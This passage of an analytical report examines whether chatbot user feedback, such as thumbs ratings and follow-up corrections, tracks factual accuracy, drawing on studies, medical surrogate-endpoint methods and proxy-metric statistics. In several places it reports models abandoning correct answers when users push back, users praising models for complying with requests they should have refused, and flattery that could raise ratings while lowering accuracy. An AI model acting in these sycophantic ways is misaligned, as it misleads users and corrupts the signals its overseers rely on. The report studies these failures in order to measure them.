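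Mistakes in sorting messages also make users look worse at spotting errors than they are. Suppose 80% of the answers that drew real corrections are wrong, but only 10% of those followed by a mislabelled message are. The 400 labelled messages then have a precision of 59%, which is 21 percentage points lower than the precision of users' real corrections. Where possible, the company should calculate precision from messages that people have confirmed are corrections.

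### How much feedback is about accuracy

Feedback is common under a broad definition. Liu and colleagues counted it in 43 of 74 second messages in LMSYS, and in 85 of 86 messages from the fifth onwards in WildChat. But their definition includes requests such as adding a label to a chart axis, and their LMSYS conversations came from an earlier dataset of conversations already known to contain feedback. The share of ordinary chatbot answers that draw a factual correction is probably far lower.

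Don-Yehiya and colleagues tried to separate objective complaints from personal ones. They collected negative feedback from public conversations in English and had a language model decide whether acting on each message would improve the answer for anyone asking the same question. For example, if a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, the original recipe wasn't wrong. The model judged 47.9% of the feedback relevant to all users. A human annotator who reviewed 165 of these decisions agreed with 86.1%, disagreed with 7.3% and lacked the knowledge to judge the rest.

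An analyst who counted every negative follow-up as a report of an error would be wrong at least half the time in data like these. The 47.9% includes complaints about missing information, and nobody established whether the users were right, so it doesn't measure the precision of corrections.

Praise is even less informative about accuracy. Liu and colleagues found that requests leading to praise were slightly more toxic than average. When they read some of these conversations, they found users praising the model for going along with requests it should have refused.

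### Testing whether feedback helps fix errors

If users' corrections contain information about errors, a model given them should repair more answers than one without them. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested this on planted errors and on real conversations.

Google's Gemini 3 Flash planted errors in answers by OpenAI's o3 model to 500 difficult questions, mostly about programming, maths and logic. It made four altered versions of each answer, 2,000 in total, by reversing a cause and its effect, removing an essential detail, swapping a name or number, or inverting a logical condition. For example, removing the condition from a database command meant to delete inactive accounts makes it delete all accounts. Annotators checked 64 of the altered answers and confirmed that 92.2% were wrong. Only 59.4% of the altered creative writing answers were wrong, so the main results exclude creative writing.

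Gemini 3 Flash also wrote the user feedback, in the style of someone typing quickly on a phone. Two models then revised each answer, once with the feedback and once without, and a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, decided whether each revision had fixed the problem. The researchers repeated the comparison with 1,000 pieces of real feedback.

| Errors | Model revising the answer | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback |
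|---|---|---|---|
| Planted | Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Planted | Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Real conversations | Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% |
| Real conversations | Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% |

The paper's detailed tables give 49.2% and 80.8% for the smaller model on planted errors, a gain of about 32 points instead of 35. Even a message as short as "Nope" added about 3 points for Gemini and 10 for Qwen, presumably because it prompted the model to look again for an error it might otherwise have left in place.

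The tests with planted errors show that accurate feedback helps, but not whether users give it, because the model that wrote each complaint had planted the error and knew the solution. Real users often know only that something looks odd, and they are sometimes mistaken.

The real conversations avoid that problem, but nobody knew the right answers, so Gemini 3.1 Pro could judge only whether a revision did what the user asked. If a user wrongly insisted on 1919 and the model changed 1893 to 1919, the revision would count as a success. Human annotators also agreed poorly with the judge on these conversations. Cohen's kappa was only 0.24 on a sample of about 63, compared with 0.81 on about 94 planted errors. The 19-point and 27-point gains are therefore much weaker evidence than the gains on planted errors.

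### When an LLM judge prefers the uncorrected answer

The researchers also looked at cases in which only the revision made with feedback fixed the problem. They asked Gemini 3.1 Pro which of the two revisions was better, without showing it the feedback.

| Errors | Model revising the answer | Cases | Judge preferred the fixed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted | Gemini 3 Flash | 205 | 54.6% |
| Planted | Qwen3-8B | 574 | about 81% |
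| Real conversations | Gemini 3 Flash | 215 | 34% |
| Real conversations | Qwen3-8B | 274 | 54% |

The judge could usually spot a planted error when nothing else differed, preferring the original answer to its corrupted copy at least 96% of the time. But two separate revisions also differ in wording and layout. Revisions made without feedback contained more style changes, and the judge seems to have rewarded those and overlooked the remaining error.

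The results for planted errors are more convincing because the researchers knew what was wrong. In real conversations, the judge may sometimes have been right to reject the "fixed" answer, and the user wrong, so the 34% doesn't mean that the judge was mistaken in the other 66% of cases. A company would do better to have experts, rather than an LLM judge, decide whether corrected answers were wrong. User corrections would be valuable for revealing errors that a judge misses, but grading by the judge alone would record those corrections as false alarms.

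### Why another study found feedback too noisy

Liu and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion with a different test. GPT-4o-mini rewrote answers that had drawn negative feedback, once using the feedback and once using only the original request. A reward model, trained to predict which answers people prefer, then compared the two versions. When the reward model's input included the feedback, the feedback-based answers won 48% of comparisons in LMSYS and 44% in WildChat. Without the feedback in its input, they won only 19% and 9%.

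The researchers also trained two small models on the rewritten answers, using 20,000 conversations for each training set. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions, models trained on answers written with feedback did better than those trained on answers written from scratch in three of four comparisons, and nearly the same in the fourth. They did worse in all four comparisons on WildBench, which has longer and more complex questions.

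The two papers can both be right because they measured different things. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested whether a revision fixed the problem the user had raised. Liu and colleagues tested whether the revision was better overall, and whether a model trained on such revisions would do better on new questions. A revised answer can correct a date and still be poor training data if the rest of it is written around one user's complaint.

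Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that the earlier study's reward model had the same weakness as their judge and failed to recognise real fixes. That is plausible for the comparisons between answers, but they didn't repeat the training experiments, so the poor WildBench results still need another explanation. Sorting errors could be one. Liu and colleagues selected their training conversations with the automatic sorter, which was right about only 30% of the messages it labelled negative, so many of the "complaints" in the training data may have been ordinary messages.

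Neither study measured how often the answers that users corrected were factually wrong. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have compared users' corrections with expert grades of the original answers.

### Inferring satisfaction from the next message

OpenAI and academic economists have used follow-up messages on a much larger scale. In their study of ChatGPT use, Chatterji and colleagues used an automated classifier to label each interaction good, bad or unknown, based on whether the user's next message suggested satisfaction (Solveo, *How People Actually Use ChatGPT*). By mid-2025, good interactions were more than four times as common as bad ones, and about seven times as common in conversations about self-expression (eDiscovery Today, *Briefing Document Overview How People Use ChatGPT*, 2025).

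Even people find these labels hard to assign. When Chatterji and colleagues checked their classifiers on 149 public conversations, human agreement on interaction quality was close to chance (kappa = 0.13). Liu and colleagues' labellers did much better, probably because deciding whether a message contains a complaint is easier than guessing how a user felt. A reply such as "And in Australia?" contains no complaint, but it could come from a satisfied user or from one who has given up on the first question.

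The study also compared the inferred satisfaction with users' direct ratings. According to a passage quoted in National Review, messages that asked for information or advice did better on both measures than messages that asked ChatGPT to produce something. This agreement supports the classifier as a measure of satisfaction across broad types of request. It is poor evidence about accuracy, because errors in response to requests for information could be harder to notice, which would raise both measures.

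### When the user is wrong

A correction and an answer can each be right or wrong, which gives four combinations. These are the possible replies when a user asks when women in New Zealand won the vote:

| | User's claim is right | User's claim is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot said 1919 (wrong) | "No, it was 1893" | "No, it was 1920" |
| Chatbot said 1893 (right) | "No, they couldn't stand for parliament until 1919" | "No, it was 1919" |

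Both replies in the first row correctly signal an error, so both count towards precision. Only "No, it was 1893" gives the company the correct answer. Training a model on "No, it was 1919" would teach it something false. The reply about parliament is true but doesn't contradict the chatbot.

Experts can separate these cases by grading in two stages. They first grade the chatbot's answer without seeing the user's reply, as they would when testing any other signal. After the company records that grade, they read the claim in the user's reply and grade it too.

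Checking whether the chatbot accepted the correction is not a safe substitute for the second stage, because chatbots can abandon correct answers when challenged. For a report released in November 2026, UNESCO and University College London challenged 15 models' correct answers to climate questions, first with simple disagreement, then with claims of expertise and finally with invented evidence. Every model abandoned some correct answers, and about eight in ten of the changes came at the first disagreement, according to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026). *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back* (Das, 2026) reports that accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points under sustained pressure.

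The behaviour varies between chatbots, and some may resist pressure better than those figures suggest. In *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist*, Illingworth (2026) points out that the report gives no results by model for this experiment. Illingworth ran a similar test on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in 27 conversations, using three false claims about climate change and three kinds of pressure. None of the chatbots gave way at the first objection. ChatGPT's free version stopped calling the claim false in five of its nine conversations, four of them after the user claimed to be a climate scientist. The sample is tiny, but the results give a company reason to measure its own chatbot's behaviour.

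An apology is evidence of error only to the extent that a chatbot apologises more often when it was wrong. Suppose users challenge 100 wrong answers and 100 right ones, and the chatbot apologises for 90 of the wrong answers and 60 of the right ones. Then 60% of its apologies follow wrong answers, compared with 50% of all challenges. If it apologised equally often in both cases, the apologies wouldn't help identify errors. TELUS Digital, which sells AI services, challenged four models from 2025 on 200 maths and reasoning questions and found that expressing doubt didn't reliably lead them to the right answer, according to CXM's *Questioning AI Rarely Improves Its Answers, Study Finds*.

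A chatbot's revised answer may also be wrong. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) notes that chatbots often make another mistake after admitting one. To find out whether corrections lead to better answers, a company needs experts to grade the revised answer separately.

The same caution applies to studies of how conversations recover. Illingworth (2026), in *I Scold My AI. I Would Fail A Student For That*, reports that researchers at Stanford analysed 249,834 conversations with Claude and found some friction in 49.7% of them. Users caused 19.4% of the friction, usually by giving too little information, and the model caused 38.6%. Both contributed more often than either did alone. Users tried to repair the problem 78.7% of the time, and challenging the model's reasoning was productive in 81.5% of cases.

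That is encouraging for people who use chatbots, but it doesn't mean 81.5% of challenges were correct. A conversation can appear to recover because the chatbot fixed an error or because it deferred to a mistaken user. The sample came from Claude's Free, Pro and Max plans in April and May 2026. Anthropic left out business customers, who may be more likely to know the subject they ask about.

### Errors that nobody corrects

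Users can correct only the errors they notice. In an October 2026 study by researchers from Stanford and the UK AI Security Institute, 416 people checked AI answers for problems such as factual errors and bias. *AI Help Nearly Halved Their Ability to Catch Its Mistakes* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that on the items where an AI assistant gave bad advice, people working alone caught 36.7% of the errors and people using the assistant caught 20.6%. Those items were probably harder than average, which would lower the catch rates. But the participants had been asked to look for mistakes, unlike ordinary chatbot users, and people who notice an error don't always write a message about it.

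An absence of corrections is weak evidence that an answer is right, especially on subjects where few users know enough to object. A company could see many corrections about popular films and hardly any about drug interactions, even if the chatbot made more mistakes about drugs. Calculating sensitivity (the share of wrong answers that users correct) separately for each subject would reveal this, provided experts also grade answers that nobody corrected.

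Corrections are the most promising of the four signals in the next table for finding factual errors, because a user who disputes an answer gives an expert a specific claim to check. Support for this advantage still comes mostly from reasoning and from experiments with planted errors. For copying, the precision column shows the share of copied answers that are right.

| Signal | Coverage | Precision | Main bias | Strength of evidence |
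|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs rating | Usually under 1% of answers; about 4% for BlenderBot 3 | 51% of disliked BlenderBot 3 messages were bad in general quality; unknown for factual errors | Users rate satisfaction, and few of them rate at all | Moderate for general quality, weak for accuracy |
| Regeneration | No published figure for factual answers | Unknown | Users also want variety, a different length or a second opinion | Very weak, with no published comparison with expert grades |
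| Copying | 27% to 35% of chat replies in one programming experiment | Unknown | Users copy wrong answers that they believe | Weak, based mainly on averages for three old coding models |
| Follow-up correction | Unknown for factual corrections | Unknown; 47.9% of negative feedback in one dataset was relevant to all users | Users correct only errors they notice, and are sometimes wrong themselves | Good that accurate feedback helps models fix errors, weak that users' corrections are accurate |

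## Comparing rating changes with accuracy changes across model versions

Even if thumbs ratings are a poor guide to the accuracy of single answers, the positivity rate may still rise and fall with accuracy from one model version to the next. A company can check this by comparing how both changed across past versions. If they usually changed in the same direction, ratings could indicate early whether the next version is more accurate.

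### Running the test

1. List every version that users tried, including any that the company withdrew or never fully released.
2. For each version change, randomly assign users to the old or the new version during the same weeks, and subtract the old version's positivity rate from the new one's.
3. Have both versions answer a fixed set of questions with known answers, and calculate the change in accuracy.
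4. Have both versions answer a new sample of real users' questions, and have experts grade the answers without knowing which version wrote them.
5. Plot each version change as one point, with the change in positivity rate on the horizontal axis and the change in accuracy on the vertical axis. Make a separate plot for each accuracy measure.

The list of versions should include withdrawn ones, because a company that releases only versions with good ratings would otherwise have few examples of falling ratings. Random assignment prevents shifts in users, questions and standards from being mistaken for effects of the new model.

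Accuracy on the fixed set can be compared over several years, although the questions can become dated. The real questions reflect what people currently ask, but they need new expert grades each time.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a way to test a new version on real conversations before release. OpenAI took recent ChatGPT conversations without identifying details and had the new model rewrite the last answer. It used this method to estimate rates of disallowed content and deception, but the same approach could also work for accuracy. The estimates sometimes had significant biases. When the old model rewrote its own answers, the results differed from those in real traffic. A company should therefore have both versions rewrite the answers, rather than compare the new version's rewrites with the old version's originals.

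### How the two tests can disagree

A message-level correlation depends on whether users react differently to right and wrong answers, while a version-level correlation also depends on what else changes between versions. In the invented example below, two companies release five versions with the same accuracy, and users rate every answer. All changes are in percentage points.

| Version change | Change in accuracy | Change in positivity rate, company A | Change in positivity rate, company B |
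|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | +4 | +0.4 | −2.9 |
| 2 to 3 | +1 | +0.1 | +2.4 |
| 3 to 4 | −2 | −0.2 | +3.6 |
| 4 to 5 | +3 | +0.3 | −2.9 |
| Phi within each version | | 0.14 to 0.16 | 0.59 to 0.76 |
| Correlation across version changes | | 1.00 | −0.93 |

Company A's users miss most errors. They give a thumbs-down to 15% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones, but these shares stay the same in every version, so the positivity rate rises and falls with accuracy.

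Company B's users dislike 80% of wrong answers. But its versions also differ in tone, which causes the share of right answers that users dislike to vary between 4% and 12%. Because at least 80% of the answers are right, these reactions to tone affect the positivity rate more than the changes in accuracy do.

Company A's perfect correlation would be hard to observe. A 4-point gain in accuracy raises its positivity rate by only 0.4 points, and measuring that rise to within 0.2 points would take about 120,000 ratings of each version. If users rated 0.6% of answers, collecting that many ratings would take about 20 million answers per version.

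### Substitute outcomes in medicine

Medical researchers have studied this problem for decades. Trials that measure survival can take years, so researchers often use a surrogate endpoint, which is something they can observe sooner, such as blood pressure or tumour growth. According to *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, a good surrogate should be associated with the outcome that matters at two levels. At the individual level, patients with better surrogate results should have better outcomes. At the trial level, treatments that improve the surrogate more should also improve the outcome more.

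The checklist compares two trial protocols. One justified using pulse wave velocity, a measure of artery stiffness, by its correlation with heart disease and death. The other justified using systolic blood pressure by citing a meta-analysis of randomised trials, which linked treatments' effects on blood pressure to their effects on cardiovascular events and deaths. Only the second provided trial-level evidence. *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement of treatments* reports that bodies deciding whether to pay for treatments generally consider this kind of evidence the most important. For thumbs ratings, the phi coefficient measures an individual-level association, and the version-level correlation is equivalent to trial-level evidence.

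In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a stricter standard, that a surrogate must capture a treatment's full effect on the true outcome. Thumbs ratings would fail this requirement whenever a new version fixed errors that users hadn't noticed. The requirement was also hard to verify in a single trial, as *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints* explains, and researchers moved towards combining many trials. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* describes a less demanding approach that Buyse and Molenberghs proposed in 1998. They measured the relative effect, the treatment's effect on the true outcome divided by its effect on the surrogate. If accuracy reliably rises by 2 points whenever the positivity rate rises by 1 point, the relative effect is 2, and ratings can predict accuracy even if users miss many errors.

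*Surrogate endpoints in oncology* describes the standard plot, with one point per trial. Researchers fit a line and report R², the share of variation in effects on the true outcome explained by effects on the surrogate. A German health agency publishes R² cut-offs for acceptable surrogates, but the paper calls them arbitrary. If rating changes and accuracy changes had a correlation of 0.7 across model versions, R² would be 0.49, so rating changes would explain about half the variation in accuracy changes.

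### Choosing proxies from past experiments

Technology companies use the same approach to find a proxy metric, a quick measure that can stand in for a slow one such as long-term revenue. *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues, 2023) uses data from 307 randomised experiments on a recommendation system. It defines a proxy's quality as the correlation between the measured effect on the proxy and the true effect on the long-term outcome.

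Their formula for the chance of a wrong decision helps in judging whether a correlation is high enough. If both kinds of change follow a normal distribution with an average of zero, the chance that they go in the same direction is

P(same direction) = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ) / π

where ρ is the correlation. At 0.7 this is 75%, so ratings would point the wrong way in about a quarter of version changes. If new versions usually improve accuracy, the formula gives the chance that both changes are above average or both below.

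*The Noise Is the Signal* (Provenzano, 2026) offers some support for skipping the version-level test and relying on the message-level one. Provenzano, who works at the online retailer Zalando, compared 69 possible proxies for profit across 262 experiments. Proxies that were more closely related to profit among individual customers also tended to agree with profit better across experiments (a rank correlation of 0.65).

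But Provenzano also describes the opposite pattern, which motivated earlier work at Netflix. Users who click more may also buy more, yet a clickbait headline can raise clicks while lowering purchases. Flattery could similarly raise a chatbot's ratings while making its answers less accurate. A good phi coefficient is therefore a reason to expect a good version-level correlation, but that correlation still needs to be tested directly.

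### Six version changes are too few

Most chatbot companies have far fewer than 262 version changes to compare. Suppose a company has six, with a correlation of 0.7. The usual 95% interval converts the correlation r to a different scale, adds and subtracts the margin, then converts back:

z = arctanh(r), with a margin of 1.96 / √(n − 3)

For r = 0.7 and n = 6, z is 0.867 and the margin is 1.132, so the limits on the z scale are −0.264 and 1.999. These convert back to correlations of −0.26 and 0.96. The true correlation between rating changes and accuracy changes could therefore be slightly negative or almost perfect.

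| Independent version changes | 95% interval for a correlation of 0.7 |
|---|---|
| 6 | −0.26 to 0.96 |
| 10 | 0.13 to 0.92 |
| 20 | 0.37 to 0.87 |
| 30 | 0.45 to 0.85 |

The company would need at least nine changes for the interval to exclude zero. It would need more if it measured each version's accuracy only once, because a score for version 3 that was low by chance would make the change from version 2 look too small and the change to version 4 look too large. Retesting the old version for each comparison avoids this problem.

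One unusual release can also dominate the result. Provenzano measures this with an effective number of experiments:

n_eff = (Σd²)² / Σd⁴

where d is each proxy change minus the average change. If a company's six changes in positivity are +0.2, +0.1, +0.3, −0.1, +0.2 and +2.3 points, n_eff is about 1.5. The fitted line then depends almost entirely on the last release. In the Zalando data, the 262 experiments had an effective number of only about ten for a typical proxy. A simple check is to recalculate the correlation six times, leaving out a different version change each time.

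### Noise in both measurements

The points on the plot are estimates, and errors in them usually weaken the correlation. If the errors in the two measurements are unrelated,

measured correlation = true correlation × √(R_p × R_a)

R_p, the reliability of the positivity changes, is the variance of the true changes divided by the variance of the measured ones. R_a is the same ratio for accuracy changes. Tripuraneni and colleagues use the equivalent adjustment, but only for noise in the proxy.

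Suppose true changes in positivity have a standard deviation of 1 point, true changes in accuracy have a standard deviation of 2 points, and the correlation between them is 0.7. The company collects about 12,800 ratings of each version, so the measured change in positivity has a standard error of 0.5 points when the positivity rate is near 80%. Experts grade 1,000 answers from each version, with different questions for each, so the measured change in accuracy has a standard error of about 1.3 points when accuracy is near 90%. The reliabilities are then 0.80 for positivity changes (R_p) and 0.69 for accuracy changes (R_a), and the measured correlation would average about 0.52.

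If both versions answer the same 1,000 questions and their grades differ on only 6% of them, the standard error falls to about 0.8 points and the expected correlation rises to 0.58.

Noise in the accuracy changes makes the slope less certain but doesn't bias it, while noise in the positivity changes flattens it. In the example, the true slope is 1.4 points of accuracy per point of positivity, but the measured slope would average 1.12. The flatter slope is still the right one for predicting the change in accuracy from a future rating comparison of the same size, because that comparison will be just as noisy. The steeper slope better describes how true changes in ratings and accuracy are related.

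Bibaut, Chou and colleagues (2024), in *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments*, found that when effects are small compared with noise, adding more experiments (here, version changes) doesn't remove this bias from the uncorrected slope. Larger experiments reduce the bias, and so does subtracting the estimated noise from the measured variances and covariances. With six version changes, though, the measured variances are so uncertain that the subtraction can give a negative variance estimate.

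If the ratings and the expert grades come from the same conversations, their errors are related, which can make the measured correlation too high. Users assigned to the new version might happen to ask easier questions, which would raise both their ratings and the measured accuracy. In a synthetic example by Tripuraneni and colleagues, the true effects have a correlation of 0.2 and the errors have a correlation of 0.7. Their settings imply a correlation of about 0.53 between the measured effects.

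Provenzano randomly splits the customers in each experiment into two halves and compares the proxy in one half with profit in the other, so that the two measurements don't share errors. Measuring a decision and its result on the same Zalando customers more than doubled the apparent benefit of choosing proxies by their uncorrected correlation (0.562 against 0.249). A chatbot company could split its users the same way, taking ratings from one half and questions for expert grading from the other.

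Subtracting shared noise can make it harder to choose between signals such as thumbs ratings, regenerations and follow-up corrections. In a simulation based on Zalando's data, uncorrected correlations ranked 82% of pairs of proxies correctly, compared with 64% for the worst correction. The shared noise contained useful information about which proxies were better, and subtracting it removed that information but left the other noise. This might not be true of chatbot signals, but a company with few version changes should compare the rankings with and without the correction.

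### Splitting each version change by subject or market

A company can get more data points by calculating the changes separately for each subject, such as health, law, travel, history and cooking. Six version changes and five subjects give 30 points. If these were independent, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.7 would be 0.45 to 0.85. But a friendlier tone would probably raise ratings in all five subjects, so the points are not fully independent.

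A rough estimate of how many independent points they are worth is

effective points = total points / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ_p × ρ_a)

where m is the number of subjects, ρ_p is the correlation between positivity changes in different subjects for the same version change, and ρ_a is the same for accuracy changes. If both are 0.7, the 30 points are worth about ten, and the interval widens to 0.13 to 0.92. Splitting by country or language has the same problem, because every market gets the same new model. Each subject or market also has fewer ratings and grades, so its changes are noisier.

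The analyst can also subtract each version's average change in ratings and accuracy from its changes in the five subjects. The remaining differences show whether ratings rose most in the subjects where accuracy rose most. The subtraction removes the effect of a tone change that users like equally in every subject. It also removes the overall change in ratings, so even if the remaining differences match closely, they don't show that a rise in the overall positivity rate means a rise in accuracy.

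The relationship may also depend on the kind of update. Ratings might follow accuracy when an update adds web search but not when it changes the chatbot's personality. Medical researchers have a similar concern about classes of drug, and *Bayesian hierarchical meta‐analytic methods for modeling surrogate relationships* develops models that let the relationship vary between treatment classes. With six version changes, a company can't estimate a separate relationship for each kind of update, but it can mark the two kinds on the plot.

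### Choosing the fixed questions

Public benchmarks are convenient, but their questions may differ from those that users ask. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 text and image questions that are easy for people, such as counting the coffee mugs in the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but they averaged 85.8% when they had to be right across repeated tries and closely related questions.

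Some of that drop is arithmetic, since a model that is right 97% of the time on independent tries is right four times in a row only 89% of the time. The consistency score is still useful for comparing versions because it leaves more room for improvement. Among those five models it ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%, while their single-try scores were within about 2 points of each other. A company could use the consistency score to find differences between versions, but compare ratings with the single-try score, because a thumbs rating usually follows a single try.

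The benchmark would be a poor sole measure of accuracy because its questions had to produce failures that people find absurd. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Users are likely to notice a chatbot miscounting mugs, so ratings could track benchmark scores but not changes in less obvious errors, such as wrong dates.

Answer length can create a false link between ratings and accuracy if longer answers raise both ratings and benchmark scores. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) notes that longer answers can score higher on HealthBench, a test of health conversations, without being more useful, so OpenAI adjusts the scores for length. From GPT-5.2 Instant to GPT-5.3 Instant, the average answer became about 20% shorter and the unadjusted score fell by 3.6 points, but the adjusted score fell by only 1.0. Most of the unadjusted drop therefore came from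 shorter answers, and a company that plotted the unadjusted scores would mistake it for a drop in quality.

### Accuracy tests built from questions that users flagged

OpenAI also measures accuracy on conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged factual errors. It reported results for GPT-5.3 Instant in *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), for GPT-5.4 in *Introducing GPT‑5.4*, and for two later models in their release documents.

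| New model | Compared with | Result on conversations that users had flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant (March 2026) | Earlier models | 22.5% fewer hallucinations with web search, 9.6% fewer without |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | GPT-5.2 | Claims 33% less likely to be false, answers 18% less likely to contain an error |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | GPT-5.4 | Claims 23% more likely to be correct, answers contain an error 3% less often |
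| GPT-5.5 Instant (May 2026) | GPT-5.3 Instant | 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims |

Thumbs ratings are better compared with accuracy results for whole answers than with results for individual claims, because users rate whole answers. The two kinds of results can differ widely. OpenAI says GPT-5.5 tends to make more claims per answer than GPT-5.4. In a hypothetical example, an old model makes 10 claims per answer and 5% of them are false, while a new model makes 13 and 3.85% are false. The share of false claims is 23% lower for the new model, but about 40% of each model's answers contain at least one error.

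OpenAI describes the flagged conversations as especially prone to errors and not representative of ordinary use. Researchers can use them to check whether a new model still makes mistakes that bothered users of an earlier one, but not to estimate how often the model is wrong overall. The set also leaves out errors that nobody noticed.

Test sets built from flagged questions can also favour the new model. Suppose two versions answer the same 10,000 questions and each gets 1,000 wrong, including 500 that both get wrong. Both versions are 90% accurate. If the test consists of the questions the old version got wrong, the new version will get half of them right and appear to have halved the error rate. Testing on the new version's errors would favour the old version by the same amount. Collecting equal numbers of flagged questions from users of each version makes the comparison fairer.

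A test built from flagged questions is also a doubtful way to validate ratings. Users flagged these questions because they noticed errors, so fixing those errors is likely to improve ratings too, and the correlation could be high even if ratings don't respond to other errors. OpenAI reports results for GPT-5.5 Instant on two further sets, one representing fact-heavy ChatGPT conversations and the other containing difficult medical, legal and financial questions. An LLM judge with web access grades all three sets. In the model's release announcement, OpenAI reports 52.5% fewer false claims on the medical, legal and financial questions, compared with the 37.3% reduction on flagged conversations.

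A company could plot each set separately, using expert grades to correct the judge's grades. If rating changes followed accuracy changes on the flagged questions but not on the representative ones, ratings would reflect only the errors that users notice.

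## Ruling out other causes of a rating change between versions

The positivity rate can change after an upgrade for reasons other than accuracy. Users may be asking different questions, different people may be rating, or the company may have moved the rating buttons. Random assignment to the old or new version controls for many of these causes, but not for other changes in the new version itself, such as a more flattering tone. Past logs often contain no random comparison.

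### A different mix of questions

If users start asking harder questions, the positivity rate can fall even though they like the new version's answers better on every type of question. An invented example:

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Positivity rate on easy questions | 90% | 91% |
| Positivity rate on hard questions | 60% | 64% |
| Hard questions' share of ratings | 20% | 40% |
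| Overall positivity rate | 84.0% | 80.2% |
| Overall rate with the old mix of questions | 84.0% | 85.6% |

Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. The remedy is to give each type of question the same weight for both versions:

adjusted positivity rate = Σ w_k × p_k

where p_k is the new version's positivity rate on question type k, and w_k is that type's share of the old version's ratings. Here the adjusted rate is 0.8 × 91% + 0.2 × 64%, or 85.6%, so a fall of 3.8 percentage points becomes a rise of 1.6. Applying the new mix to both versions instead gives a rise of 2.2 points. Either choice is reasonable, but the company should use one mix for all its versions, and the same mix for the accuracy figures that it compares with the ratings.

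Whoever sorts the questions should see only each question and any earlier messages. A sorter who sees the answer might label a question hard because the chatbot got it wrong. The adjustment misses changes within a category, such as hard questions getting harder. Repeating the calculation with finer categories gives some idea of how much these changes matter.

Such shifts are realistic. Chatterji and colleagues found that messages unrelated to work grew from 53% to more than 70% of ChatGPT use. Satisfaction also differs by topic. According to eDiscovery Today, the study's classifier labeled about two interactions good for every bad one in multimedia and technical help, compared with seven in self-expression. If good interactions got a thumbs up as often as bad ones got a thumbs down, the positivity rate would be about 67% for multimedia and technical help and 88% for self-expression.

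A new model can also cause a shift in the mix of questions. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) found that each participant's range of topics widened over time, with a marked rise after the release of GPT-4o. The study doesn't establish that GPT-4o caused this, but people who find a model more capable could easily start giving it harder work. Random assignment wouldn't prevent that, so the company should compare the mix of questions even in a randomised test.

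### Different people rating

A chatbot's users can change a great deal between upgrades. Among ChatGPT users with typically masculine or feminine names, the share with feminine names rose from 37% in January 2024 to 52% in July 2025, according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*. By May 2025, adoption was growing more than four times as fast in the lowest-income countries as in the highest-income ones. Neither figure is specific to users who rate responses, but newcomers may have different rating habits from early adopters. *Who's in Charge?* also warns that the pool of rated Claude conversations may have changed as the models improved.

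One check is to take only the people who rated both versions and average the change in each person's positivity rate. This removes the effect of some people being more generous raters than others. But when coverage is below 1%, few users will have rated both versions, and those who did may be unusually keen to rate. Reweighting by country, subscription plan and time since joining uses more of the data, but it can adjust only for what the company has recorded.

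The positivity rate can also rise because dissatisfied users leave. Suppose 100 users each rate one answer, 80 with a thumbs up and 20 with a thumbs down. If ten of the dissatisfied users then leave and the rest rate as before, the rate rises from 80% to 89% (80 out of 90), although nobody likes the chatbot any better. Those ten may even have left because of the new version. A company should therefore report how many users remain active on each version alongside the positivity rate.

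### A moved or reworded button

An interface redesign can change the positivity rate even if the answers stay the same. Suppose users click thumbs up on 4 in every 1,000 answers and thumbs down on 1, so the positivity rate is 80%. If a more prominent thumbs-down button doubles the dislikes, the rate falls to 67%. Tracking the two counts separately would make the cause easier to recognise, because likes would stay at 4 per 1,000 while dislikes jumped on the day of the redesign.

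While investigating complaints about Codex, its coding agent, OpenAI added the options "bug", "good result", "bad result" and "other" to the feedback command and encouraged more people to use it (Tibo, 2025, *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*). These changes helped engineers trace individual problems, but they make the volume of feedback before and after hard to compare.

The simplest precaution is to avoid changing the buttons and the model in the same week. For past data, one can compare the jump in ratings when the buttons changed with the jumps at other times. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) does this for Chatbot Arena votes, using eleven major changes to the voting page and 36 dates with no major change. The estimated jumps averaged 1.6 percentage points in both cases, so the redesigns had no clear effect. The dates of the changes came from the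 public code history, and some changes may have reached the website later.

### Novelty

People may rate a new version generously because its style is fresh, or harshly because they miss the old one. Either reaction could fade within weeks. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have measured how long these reactions affect thumbs ratings.

A company can measure how ratings change as users get used to a new version by giving it to a second random group four weeks after the first. In week five, the second group is new to the version and the first has had it for a month. Suppose the positivity rate is 84% in the second group, 81% in the first, and 80% among users still on the old version. The new version's advantage is then 4 points at first but only 1 point after a month.

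The 3-point drop may not all come from novelty wearing off, because users can discover errors over those weeks that they missed at first. If expert-graded accuracy is the same in both groups and the later dislikes fall mostly on answers the experts marked wrong, users have probably become better at spotting mistakes.

### Rising expectations

Chen and colleagues used Chatbot Arena to find out whether people become harder to please. The site hides the models' names, so their reputations can't influence the votes. The researchers kept only votes on models that stay the same, either dated versions published by the developer or models with fixed weights that anyone can download. This left 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs of models, cast between May 2023 and August 2024.

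They focused on votes for "both are bad". In their model of the decision, a voter clicks this button when

max(q_a, q_b) < r

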